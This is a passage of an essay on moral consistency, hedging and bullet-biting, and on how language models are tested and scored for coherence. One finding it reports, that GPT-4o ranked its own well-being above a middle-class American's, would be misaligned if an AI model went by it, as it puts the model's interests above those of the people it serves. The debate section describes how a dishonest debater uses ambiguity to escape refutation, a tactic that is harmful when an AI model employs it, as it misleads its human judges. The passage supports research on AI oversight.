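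The same trick can defend an ethical principle such as "other things being equal, we should choose the option that comes first alphabetically." Whenever we shouldn't choose that option, there is an independent explanation, for example, that someone would get hurt.

Earman and colleagues' main objection is that laws with open-ended clauses make no predictions. Suppose the law is that, other things being equal, all Fs are Gs, and we learn that some object is an F. We can't infer that the object is a G, or even that it probably is, because the law doesn't specify how often something interferes. We could assume that nothing interferes in this case. If we can check that assumption, we can write it into the law and drop the clause; otherwise, the prediction depends on something untestable.

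Their example of a removable clause comes from the rule that a heated metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in temperature. The rule fails if, for example, someone hammers the end of the bar or encases it in rigid material. Physicists can replace the endless list of exceptions with a single condition, that no external stresses act on the bar's surface.

They still allow that qualified statements can be useful. If an oncologist says that smoking causes cancer, other things being equal, we can ask why she doesn't say that it prevents cancer. She might reply that smokers get lung cancer more often than other people, and that compounds in tobacco smoke make cells cancerous in the laboratory. These claims are testable, and the qualified sentence is convenient shorthand for them. We can ask the same of someone who holds that, other things being equal, we should do what saves the most lives.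 If they explain why they prefer this to the opposite principle by pointing to the two islands or to the distribution of scarce drugs, they have given us verdicts to examine.

A few examples can also narrow an exception clause without fully defining it. *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* offers the generalization that only aristocrats became officers in the eighteenth-century British navy, unless the man was an aristocrat's protégé, or there was fraud, or he had been especially gallant as a sailor, "or something like that". A reader can tell that being good at cards would not count as a similar exception. Similarly, if someone would save the most lives "unless it takes killing, torture or something like that", we can predict that they will object to abducting a stranger to take a kidney.

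### Duties that can be outweighed

W. D. Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930) shows that a qualified moral principle can have a good deal of content. Ross held that we have several basic duties, which he called prima facie duties, including duties to keep promises, make up for wrongs we have done, help others and not harm them. Each determines what we should do unless another duty outweighs it.

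This resembles "unless something interferes", but Ross limits what can interfere to a short list of other duties. If only one of them bears on a case, we must do what it requires. A duty also still matters after it is outweighed. Someone who breaks a promise in order to help at an accident has acted rightly, but still owes something to the person they let down. The alphabetical principle has no such implications, because renaming the options never changes what we should do or what we owe anyone afterwards. Ross also thought that the duty not to harm is normally stricter than the duty to help, and that we may not in general kill one person to keep another alive. His theory therefore implies an answer about the surgeon before anyone raises the case.

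Ross gave no formula for weighing the duties against each other. When a fairly serious promise conflicts with a fairly large benefit to someone else, he left the decision to judgment about the particular case. In such cases, a follower of Ross can reach almost any verdict and then choose weights that fit it.

We can therefore test a qualification by checking whether it names the exceptions in advance, or at least lets us predict the speaker's verdict on a new case. We could give the written principle to a reader who doesn't know the speaker's verdicts and ask them to predict those verdicts for the trolley, the loop and other cases. A second reader would predict verdicts on the same cases without seeing the principle. We need this comparison because most people's moral verdicts are easy to guess. If the first reader does no better than the second, the principle has little content. The test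 detects hedging but not bullet-biting, because the verdicts of someone who applies a simple principle without exceptions are especially easy to predict.

### Hedging and honest uncertainty

A person who is 70% confident that we should always do what saves the most lives has not hedged in this sense, because the claim keeps all its content and the number describes their attitude to it. The number doesn't remove the contradiction either. If their credences in the other two surgeon claims are still 0.99 and 0.95, the total is 2.64, well over the limit.

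Testers can also score a credence when they know the answers. If a person is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims to which they assign 70% are true. Testers can score some verbal expressions of uncertainty the same way. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches phrases to probabilities using earlier research on how people interpret 35 common expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), language models rate how confident a sentence sounds, from 0 to 100, by its wording alone.

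These methods work for words like "probably", but not for "in some sense" or "other things being equal". Those phrases change what the speaker claims, so a scorer has to work out the claim before asking how confident the speaker is in it.

Language models often express too little uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier research in which models favored decisive answers and seldom hedged. In one experiment, their stated confidence averaged 94% and stayed close to the maximum whether their explanations were good or bad.

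### How automated judges treat hedged and vague answers

The way developers train and test models may encourage this. They often use a reward model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, or have a language model judge the answers. Both tend to give lower scores to answers that express doubt.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested language models that marked answers to factual questions against a reference answer. Adding phrases such as "I'm not sure" to correct answers from GPT-4 reduced the share that GPT-4o accepted from 92.7% to 73.7%, and the share that the small model Llama 3 8B accepted from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4 Turbo showed no such drop. Human markers were about 87% accurate both with and without the phrases.

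Later work found the same tendency in other models, to very different degrees. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2026) took pairs of chat responses and rewrote the better one to sound less confident and the worse one to sound more confident. The rewriting reversed 5.9% of the originally correct verdicts from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68.4% of those from Prometheus, a small model trained specifically for judging.

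*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. All five preferred a wrong answer without the phrase to the same wrong answer with it. Adding the phrase to the correct answer reduced their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

Fein and colleagues reduced this bias by identifying a direction in each reward model's internal activations that separates hedged answers from direct ones, and removing it. The corrected models scored direct answers higher than hedged ones on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and lower where they had ranked them wrongly, which is roughly how a good judge should treat uncertainty.

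Vagueness has had the opposite effect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared specific answers with vaguer versions that made many broad claims. For example, a specific answer about exercise might explain that it reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while a vague one might say that it helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being. Most of the pairs were about research on language processing. Reward models chose the vague answer much more often than people did, and so disagreed with the majority of human judges on more than half of the pairs. Language models acting as judges also favored vagueness more than people did.

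Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the people whose preferences train the reward models may penalize vague statements less because such statements are harder to falsify. Extra training on pairs in which the vague answer was worse cut the disagreement by 22.8 percentage points.

A judge may dislike a hedge that improves the score from a contradiction checker. The judge usually sees one answer, or two answers to the same question, and an answer full of qualifications is less useful to the person who asked. A contradiction checker only compares answers to different questions, which is the only way to see that the hedge has avoided a conflict between them.

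Adding a judge to a consistency score might therefore remove the wrong hedges. A model could do well on both by dropping "I'm not sure", which can be an honest report of uncertainty, and keeping to broad statements that sound confident and conflict with nothing. The experiments mostly used factual questions and everyday requests, so they are only indirect evidence about principles with exception clauses.

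A developer could train the judge to prefer specific answers, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can shift the pressure of training toward others. Judges can also mistake irrelevant detail for substance. When Zhou and colleagues added specific figures and technical terms to the worse response and removed them from the better one, Auto-J, another model trained for judging, reversed 75.1% of its correct verdicts. Moonshot's Kimi K2, a large general-purpose model, reversed only 1.4%.

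### Questioning the speaker

An obvious reply is that hedging works only until somebody asks a follow-up question, such as whether "other things being equal" covers the bystander in the trolley problem, or which sense of "should" the speaker means. Each answer adds a commitment, and a speaker who adjusts the answers to suit the moment will eventually contradict themselves.

Researchers studying debate as a way to supervise AI tried to build this into the rules. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which two people debated in front of a judge who knew less about the subject than they did. One defended the correct answer to a question, often a physics puzzle, and the other defended a wrong one. The dishonest debater could often avoid refutation by exploiting an ambiguous term.

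In a simplified example, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). They argue that three lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. If challenged about either range, they can defend their count by including 5 in it. This counts 5 twice, but the mistake is hard to explain to a judge in a few words when the concepts are less familiar than "between".

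The remedy was cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, which doesn't know what has been said since, and quote the answer to the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this as erasing the opponent's memory of the current context and asking them to commit to whether a statement is true or false. This is possible with an AI system. With people, the researchers could imitate it by using teams whose members were not allowed to talk to each other. If the copy answers that "between 5 and 10" excludes 5, the second range contains only one prime. If it includes 5, the two ranges overlap and their totals can't simply be added. If different copies give different answers, the judge can see the inconsistency.

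The researchers supported the idea with practical examples and a mathematical result. In an idealized model, debate without cross-examination can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, a class that is thought to be much larger and includes problems whose solutions may be far too long for the judge to read.

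Cross-examination has limits. Honest speakers also use ambiguous terms, so a judge can't penalize every ambiguity. A speaker can answer a follow-up question with another hedge, unless the rules require a definite answer. Barnes and Christiano identified the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a debater presents a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate, so the opponent doesn't know which step to question.

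More recent studies include some form of questioning, but they don't show how well it works against hedging. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyzes a mathematical model in which one debater must state a probability for each step of a computation, and the other can accept or dispute it. Every claim in the model is a number, so vague wording is impossible. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges could ask GPT-4o for clarification, both when two copies debated and when a single copy gave advice. Because judges could ask questions in both conditions, comparing the two doesn't show what effect the questions had.

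*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) addresses a different danger of ambiguity. Models trained to be truthful might drift toward the same position and only appear to disagree because they word it differently. The researchers designed the debates to prevent this. As the title indicates, debate helped humans correct their judgments but didn't help weaker AI models do so, so a developer can't assume that a weak automated judge would make good use of a cross-examination.

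## Accepting absurd consequences

Cross-examination does little against people who bite the bullet, because they already answer every question plainly. They say yes when asked whether the surgeon should kill the patient, and they give the same answer when asked about the same case at another hospital.

Logic can't settle whether someone is right to accept an absurd consequence of their theory. A theory T entails a consequence E if T cannot be true unless E is true. When E seems false, one person may accept T and conclude that E is true, while another rejects E and concludes that T is false. Both arguments are valid, and both people end up with consistent views. Consistency only rules out accepting T while rejecting E.

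### The same conflict in numbers

The same symmetry holds for credences. If a theory T implies a claim E, as evidential decision theory implies that one should take only one box in Newcomb's problem, nobody should be more confident in T than in E. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in T and 0.05 in E can fix this by lowering their credence in T to 0.05 or raising their credence in E to 0.3. Both repairs change one credence by 0.25 and satisfy the constraint, so a scorer who checks only the constraint gives them the same mark.

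The scorer could instead look for the smallest change that restores consistency. A common measure of a change is the sum of the squared adjustments. By this measure, the best repair sets both credences to 0.175. Each moves by 0.125, so the sum is about 0.031, half the sum for either one-sided repair.

This compromise is 0.175 regardless of the evidence, whether T has survived decades of criticism and E merely sounds odd, or T is a guess and nearly everyone rejects E after careful thought. But it does depend on how we measure the changes. If we add the changes without squaring them, every shared value from 0.05 to 0.3 gives a total of 0.25, so none is better than any other. If we square the changes in the logarithm of the odds, the best shared value is about 0.13. A scorer could give more weight to changes in firmly held judgements, but would then have to decide how much more.

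### Smart, Lewis and Huemer

Philosophers who accept an absurd consequence usually explain why. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with his opponent Bernard Williams, J. J. C. Smart discussed a case from H. J. McCloskey that is much like the surgeon's. The sheriff of a small town can prevent riots that would kill hundreds of people, but only by framing and executing an innocent man. Utilitarians often reply that people might discover the deception and lose respect for the law. Smart saw that McCloskey could stipulate that nobody finds out. He conceded that a utilitarian might then have to act unjustly, said he was not happy about it, and hoped that no such case would ever arise.

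Smart kept the theory anyway for two main reasons. He suspected that our feelings about particular cases come partly from moral conditioning in childhood, and thought we should discount them where we can. He also pointed out that the alternative is terrible, since a sheriff who refuses may leave hundreds of people to die painfully.

David Lewis defended a stranger claim in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), that other possible worlds are as real as ours. Philosophers often explain possibility in terms of possible worlds. Donkeys could have talked, for example, if there is a possible world in which they do. Most philosophers treat these worlds as abstract descriptions or useful fictions, but Lewis held that donkeys really do talk somewhere, in a space and time unconnected to our own. He argued that this hypothesis simplifies our theories of possibility, belief, properties and much else,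 and that its usefulness is a reason to believe it, just as the usefulness of sets gives mathematicians reason to believe in them.

Many people responded to Lewis's theory with what he called an incredulous stare. He admitted he couldn't answer it, but he didn't think it settled the question. He accepted that the conflict with common sense was a real disadvantage of his theory and argued that the benefits outweighed it. He also spent a long chapter on rival theories that seek the same benefits from abstract substitutes for worlds, and found serious problems with each kind.

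Lewis also made it a rule never to put forward a theory that he couldn't believe in his least philosophical moments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes a similar remark of his, that "no real equilibrium has been reached" if our official theories conflict with what we can't help thinking outside the philosophy room.

Michael Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) accepts what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population, however large and happy, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Huemer compares three worlds, in which a welfare level above 0 means a life is worth living.

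| World | People and their welfare | Total welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | The same 1 million at 101, plus 99 million others at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | The same 100 million as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

A+ seems better than A, because everyone in A is better off in A+ and the added people have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because the same people have more welfare in total and share it equally. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A, provided that "better than" is transitive. The same argument works for any happy population, with different numbers. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to give up one of three principles that are hard to deny. Huemer also gave reasons to distrust the intuition against the conclusion, including that people can't grasp how much good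 a huge number of slightly good lives would contain.

### Reasons to side with the theory

Huemer's point about huge numbers is a debunking argument, which explains an intuition in a way that gives us less reason to trust it. Peter Singer offered another, about a variant of the trolley problem in which the only way to save five people is to push a large person off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Many people who would divert the trolley in the original case refuse to push. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2001 experiment in which Joshua Greene and colleagues found more activity in brain areas that process emotion when people considered such close-up cases. Singer's explanation is that our ancestors faced close-range violence throughout our evolution, whereas people have been able to kill by diverting a trolley for only a century or two. He thought this difference had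 no moral importance and concluded that we shouldn't rely on the reaction it produces.

Training in philosophy doesn't seem to prevent such problems. In 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and wording of cases affected professional philosophers' verdicts, and that neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effect.

Evolution probably also explains why we think suffering is bad, a judgement utilitarians rely on. A debunker therefore has to show that the intuition against E is less reliable than the judgements that support T. Even then, they have only removed a reason to reject E, without giving a reason to accept it.

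Theories have sometimes been right about consequences that seemed absurd. When Augustin Fresnel entered his wave theory of light in a French Academy of Sciences competition in 1818, one of the judges, Siméon Poisson, worked out that it implied a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow, and took this as an objection. François Arago then did the experiment and found the spot. In ethics, Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay around 1785, which he never published, arguing that utilitarianism gave no grounds for punishing sex between men, then a capital crime in England. Most of his contemporaries would have thought the conclusion monstrous.

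We can't tell from such examples how often absurd consequences turn out to be true, because people remember these successes better than the many theories that failed. Arago could test Fresnel's theory by looking for the spot, but we think Bentham was right largely because our own moral judgements agree with his. Someone who dismisses moral intuitions in general therefore can't cite Bentham's success in support.

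### A consistent view that requires murder

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that someone could follow reflective equilibrium, the usual method of ethics, and still end up with a monstrous view. John Rawls, who proposed the method for ethics, wanted it to start from considered judgements, which people make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain. These conditions don't limit what someone may judge, so a person who meets them could judge that morality requires them to kill people at random. They could then find a principle that implies this, and revise every belief that conflicts with it until their whole view fits together.

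This person hasn't bitten a bullet, because random killing never seemed wrong to them. But someone who started with ordinary views could bite enough bullets to reach the same position, and would then give the same answers. A tester who sees only those answers can't tell the two people apart, and would need a record of their earlier views to find out which one had overridden a firm judgement.

Some defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that the justification comes from the process. Someone who had considered every relevant principle, objection and scientific finding would have had many chances to abandon the judgement about killing. If they still held it, they would resemble a scientist who still believes in creationism after considering all the evidence, and we wouldn't blame the scientific method for that. Others accept that a person whose initial judgements are so different from ours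 may reasonably reach such a conclusion, which concedes that the method doesn't protect against bad starting judgements.

Kelly and McGrath suggest admitting only judgements that we are justified in holding. Carl Knight, a political philosopher, doubts that this would help, because we often have little evidence even for judgements we hold firmly. For example, it is hard to say what evidence we have that cruelty is wrong, other than that it seems wrong.

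### What earns a bullet

Probability theory gives a rough idea of how much support someone needs before accepting an absurd consequence. Suppose again that their credence in E is 0.05, and that they haven't yet heard any argument for T. Their credence in T should then be at most 0.05, which is odds of 1 to 19. To raise it to 0.3, which is odds of 3 to 7, the arguments must multiply the odds by about 8. The evidence they cite must therefore be about eight times as probable if T is true as if T is false. Nobody can measure such ratios exactly in philosophy, but we can use the calculation to identify three things to look for.

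One is how firmly the person rejected E. If their credence in E was 0.001 instead of 0.05, the arguments would have to multiply the odds by about 430. But firm judgements can be unreliable, since a person who believes in random killing may be very sure of it. Weak judgements can also be worth keeping. Rawls proposed discarding hesitant judgements, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who feels only a slight pull toward equality. If they ignored that pull, they would lose something that could have improved their view.

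The support for T must also be independent of the conclusion. Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, required background theories to support a principle on grounds other than the judgements it already fits. Suppose I am convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and I defend this as a principle using the theories that nobody should be badly off except through their own choice and that nobody is responsible for their choices. If my only reason for believing the second theory is my original conviction, the argument adds no support for the principle. Similarly, if a utilitarian distrusts intuitions about killing only because they conflict with utilitarianism, she has no independent reason to dismiss them.

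Finally, the person must have tried alternatives to T. Suppose that four other theories start with the same credence as T, explain our other judgements equally well and don't imply E. Then our credence in T can't exceed 1/5, however well T explains those judgements. Someone who never looked for rivals could easily have too much credence in T. For example, the principle that we should always save the most lives gives plausible verdicts about rescue boats and scarce drugs. But so does the principle that we should save the most lives unless this requires using someone's body, so those verdicts give us no reason to accept that the surgeon should kill the patient.

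Huemer does well by these standards. He argues from principles that many opponents of the repugnant conclusion accept, and anyone who disagrees has to say which principle to reject. Lewis examined his rivals at length and openly counted his view's conflict with common sense against it. Smart's case is weaker. He appealed mainly to readers who already feel a general benevolence toward everyone, and he was inclined to reject the practice of testing principles against our feelings about cases. Someone who rejects that practice will find few consequences that could count against their theory.

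A tester could check whether a language model bites bullets too easily by varying the argument it reads. Separate instances would report their credence in E after reading a good argument for T, a clearly flawed one, or none. If the flawed argument raises the credence as much as the good one does, the model is accepting E without weighing the reasons for it.

### When values conflict

Rejecting T and accepting E both assume that we must give something up. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, questions this assumption for ethics. He starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that true things are connected in a web, while lies don't fit in. This is plausible for geography. If Paris is west of Prague, then Prague is east of Paris, and a mistake on one map will conflict with other maps. Someone who finds such a conflict should be less confident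 in both claims until they know which is wrong.

Queloz follows philosophers such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, who held that we have many distinct values, which can conflict and can't be measured in a common unit. Suppose that kindness favors telling a lie and honesty forbids it. On this view, neither belief has to be mistaken, and the conflict is no reason to doubt either. We have to judge which value matters more here. We then regret overruling the other value, and that regret may lead us to apologize or make amends. If Queloz is right, filtering a model's moral beliefs until they are consistent would distort them.

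This objection does not defeat every consistency test. "Kindness favors the lie" and "honesty counts against it" are compatible, so a well-designed checker would accept both. Someone who has to act still needs a single decision, and a tester can object if a model both recommends and condemns the same act in the same circumstances. The objection is stronger against constraints that link different cases. If the importance of honesty depends on the situation, a verdict about one lie may imply little about another.

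Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues (2026) take a related position in *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, an ICML paper. They distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that inconsistency of each kind is sometimes justified and even desirable. They still value consistency, but would let a model depart from it for a recognizable moral or contextual reason that the model makes transparent. They think benchmarks that treat moral consistency as unconditionally good may do harm. One of the four authors, Itamar Pres, also co-wrote the proposal to train language models for self-consistency.

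The obvious reply is that inconsistency often comes from error. A model may answer similar questions differently because of bias, chance or the user's stated wishes, and a tester who attributes every conflict to competing values will miss these faults. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for contradictions within a single ethical tradition, so that disagreement between traditions could not explain them. They gave three small open models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, three versions of each scenario from the standpoint of utilitarianism, duty-based ethics or virtue ethics. AI agents and human annotators then translated the answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs. Up to 78% of the pairs contained a contradiction, depending on the scenario and tradition.

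Nokhiz and colleagues conclude that a model has to be coherent before anyone can align it with human values, because otherwise its own values keep changing. The experiment only partly supports this. The three versions raised slightly different moral tensions, so some differences between the answers may have been appropriate. Larger models might also do better. But competing values can hardly justify contradictions within utilitarianism, which in its usual form recognizes only one value.

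Requiring a transparent reason helps to separate justified inconsistency from error only if the tester checks whether the model applies that reason in other cases. Suppose a model recommends turning the trolley but opposes operating in the transplant case because patients trust their surgeons. It should then also give weight to trust when, for example, a doctor considers breaking a patient's confidence. Without such a check, a model could explain away any contradiction by mentioning a conflict of values.

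### Consistent preferences about human lives

A language model's choices can be highly consistent and still imply something most people find repugnant. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 models pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and fitted a utility function, which assigns every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The predicted probability that the model chooses x over y is

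Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts a score on the normal curve into a probability. The closer the predictions are to the model's actual choices, the better a single ranking describes them.

Larger models fitted such rankings better and produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If a model chose by flipping a coin, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive. This definition tests only consistency, since it doesn't require any preference to support another.

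They then estimated how the models trade lives against each other. For each country, they fitted the utility of N lives with a curve of the form a ln N + b, and used the curves to calculate how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about ten lives in the United States had the same utility as one in Japan, and about ten Christian lives had the same utility as one atheist life. GPT-4o also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

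None of this violates transitivity. There are almost 40 million ways to rank eleven countries, and all of them are transitive, as is the view that all lives count equally. Preferences that become more consistent as models grow do not necessarily become more acceptable.

Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly. A tester who compared this denial with its choices would find a contradiction. A developer could remove it by making the model either choose as if lives counted equally or say openly that Japanese lives are worth more. The consistency score would be the same either way, so the developer needs a standard from outside the model to decide. Mazeika and colleagues used a simulated assembly of citizens and trained Llama 3.1 8B to match its preferences. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority votes rose from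 73.2% to 90.6%.

Critics have questioned whether the trade-offs are real. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a scale with a neutral midpoint. It chose "No preference" for every pair. On a scale without a midpoint, it favored some countries over others. They averaged these ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so they didn't test the ten-to-one figure.

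Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first. Averaging over both orders turns this habit into a 50–50 split, which counts as indifference. It also makes the utility function fit better. A forced choice can therefore reveal indifference, so the missing neutral option may not fully explain the ranking. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), it is hard to learn a model's priorities without making it choose between values, but forced binary choices make answers very sensitive to wording and generalize poorly.

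A neutral answer can also be evasive. A model that answers "no preference" to every pair of options never has cyclic preferences, just as a model that spreads its credence evenly over all possible worlds never breaks a law of probability. Varying the number of lives at stake would help to tell equal concern from evasion. A model that values all lives equally should be neutral between saving one person in Japan and one in the United States, but should prefer saving ten people in either country to saving one in the other.

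Newer experiments suggest that the exchange rates depend heavily on the task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose between outcomes in five contexts, which were a bare question and the writing of a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other contexts. A tester who asks every question in the same context would miss such differences.

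In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested models on amounts of money instead of simple choices, asking them what a person would be willing to pay for various items. If someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, a payment of $10 should make them indifferent to swapping the better item for the worse one. The researchers concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the models' answers. A model can thus rank outcomes consistently but be inconsistent about how much better one is than another.

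Consistent choices may also have little influence on what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions, but those questions still only asked the models what they would choose. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferences affect effort. The utility functions they fitted to seven more recent models predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition.

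Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work models did for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. The models could do better, since judges preferred the work they produced when urged to make an effort in 76.8% of comparisons. They also wrote worse when the prize would fund something plainly harmful. So if a model consistently accepts an objectionable trade-off between lives on a questionnaire, that is weak evidence that it would work harder to bring the trade-off about.

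## What probabilistic measures of coherence reward

A scorer who wants a single coherence score for a whole view can choose between two families of formulas. Violation measures record how far a set of credences departs from the laws of probability. Support measures record how much the claims raise one another's probability, which comes closer to coherence in the full sense. Any set of credences that obeys the laws, however uninformative, gets a perfect score on a violation measure. Support measures distinguish between such sets, but a speaker can raise the score on each of these measures by at least one of hedging, vacuity and bullet-biting.

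### The largest guaranteed profit

Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of credences obeys the laws of probability exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it, meaning a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who trades at those credences. Andrews and Sarkar use a measure based on this theorem, the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee. They call it a measure of coherence, although it tests only consistency.

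The calculation starts from a list of the possible worlds that the claims distinguish. Let M_ij be 1 if claim i is true in world j and 0 if it is false, and let p_i be the credence in claim i. A bet of size b_i on that claim costs b_i × p_i and pays b_i if the claim is true. A negative b_i is a bet against the claim. A computer then looks for the bets whose worst result is as good as possible:

maximize over b the minimum over j of Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i), where Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1.

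Total stakes must be limited because a bettor with a guaranteed profit could otherwise increase it indefinitely by raising the stakes. Finding the largest guaranteed profit is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly, but the list of worlds can become very long. Fifty logically independent claims produce about 10^15 worlds.

In the surgeon example, someone had credences of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.95 in three claims of which at most two can be true. A bettor can sell this person a third of a bet on each claim, taking in 2.84/3, or about 0.95, and paying out at most 2/3, for a guaranteed profit of 0.28. The profit equals the distance to the nearest consistent set of credences, measured by the largest change to any one of them. Lowering each credence by 0.28 gives 0.62, 0.71 and 0.67, which add up to 2. Andrews and Sarkar show that the profit and the distance are always equal.

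After that correction the profit is zero, as it is if the person instead escapes the contradiction by hedging, retreating to a vacuous claim or biting the bullet. Withdrawing a claim can never increase the profit, because it only removes a bet that the bettor could already have declined.

De Finetti's theorem holds in both directions, so the test is complete. If a model passes, no further check of the same answers could show that it breaks the laws of probability, as Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*. But the probabilities behind those answers could still be terrible. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is "perfectly coherent" but certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

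### Language models forecasting stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar applied the measure to 15 language models. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked about the next day's return, which could fall into one of four ranges. Those ranges and their combinations yield 14 yes/no questions, such as whether the return would fall in either of the middle two. Each model answered each question in a separate session.

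The most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, allowed an average guaranteed profit of 0.002 per unit staked, while the least consistent, Mistral Small 3.2, allowed 0.199. In one set of answers, GPT-OSS-120B gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighboring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined, instead of their sum, 0.7833. Randomness explains little of this inconsistency, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions.

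The models' accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216 (lower is better). The more consistent models tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation was 0.91, even stronger than in JevBench.

By our calculation, a forecaster who ignored the data and gave each range a probability of 1/4 would have allowed a guaranteed profit of exactly zero, better than all 15 models. The squared errors on the 14 questions would add up to 3 whichever range the return fell in, giving a Brier score of 3/14, or 0.214. That is slightly more accurate than the worst of the models. Daily returns are hard to predict, so accuracy scores do little to distinguish an uninformative forecast from an informed one.

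The guaranteed profit also depends on how closely the questions are connected. In one comparison, Andrews and Sarkar used eight questions in each version, four of which asked which range stock A would fall in. In the linked version, the other four asked whether A would fall in one particular range while stock B fell in each of its four, so these answers had to add up to an earlier one. In the dispersed version, the joint questions concerned different ranges of A. The guaranteed profit was 0.001 higher in the linked version, and 0.002 higher in a similar comparison across two days. Dividing a score by the number of claims therefore doesn't make it fair, because incoherence is harder to detect in someone who speaks on unconnected topics.

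How the tester asks the questions can matter more than any of this. GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency almost disappeared when it was given all 14 questions in one session, but irrelevant remarks in the prompt could increase it tenfold. One of the worst was a note from a user who said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%.

### Four measures of support

For two claims, A and B, the four best-known support measures are:

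- Tomoji Shogenji's ratio, P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)). It equals 1 if the claims are independent, is higher if they support each other, and has no maximum.
- The overlap measure, which David Glass and Erik Olsson proposed independently: P(A and B) / P(A or B). It runs from 0, when the claims can't both be true, to 1, when they are true in exactly the same circumstances. It has no agreed neutral point.
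- The difference measure, which Douven and Meijs (2007), in *Measuring coherence*, preferred to two alternatives. It averages how much each claim raises the other's probability, P(A | B) − P(A) and P(B | A) − P(B), where P(A | B) is the probability of A given B. Its neutral point is 0.
- Branden Fitelson's measure, which also averages the support in both directions but uses a formula from John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim. The support that B gives A is (P(B | A) − P(B | not A)) / (P(B | A) + P(B | not A)). It is set at 1 if B entails A and at −1 if B entails that A is false. The neutral point is again 0.

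Shogenji's ratio and overlap extend to larger sets by including more claims in each part of the formula. The other two measures average the support between every two groups of claims that share no members. Roche (2013), in *Coherence and probability*, gives the number of terms in this average for n claims as 3^n − 2^(n+1) + 1, which is 12 for three claims and 50 for four. Ten claims require 57,002 terms, so these two measures can't be applied directly to a whole philosophy.

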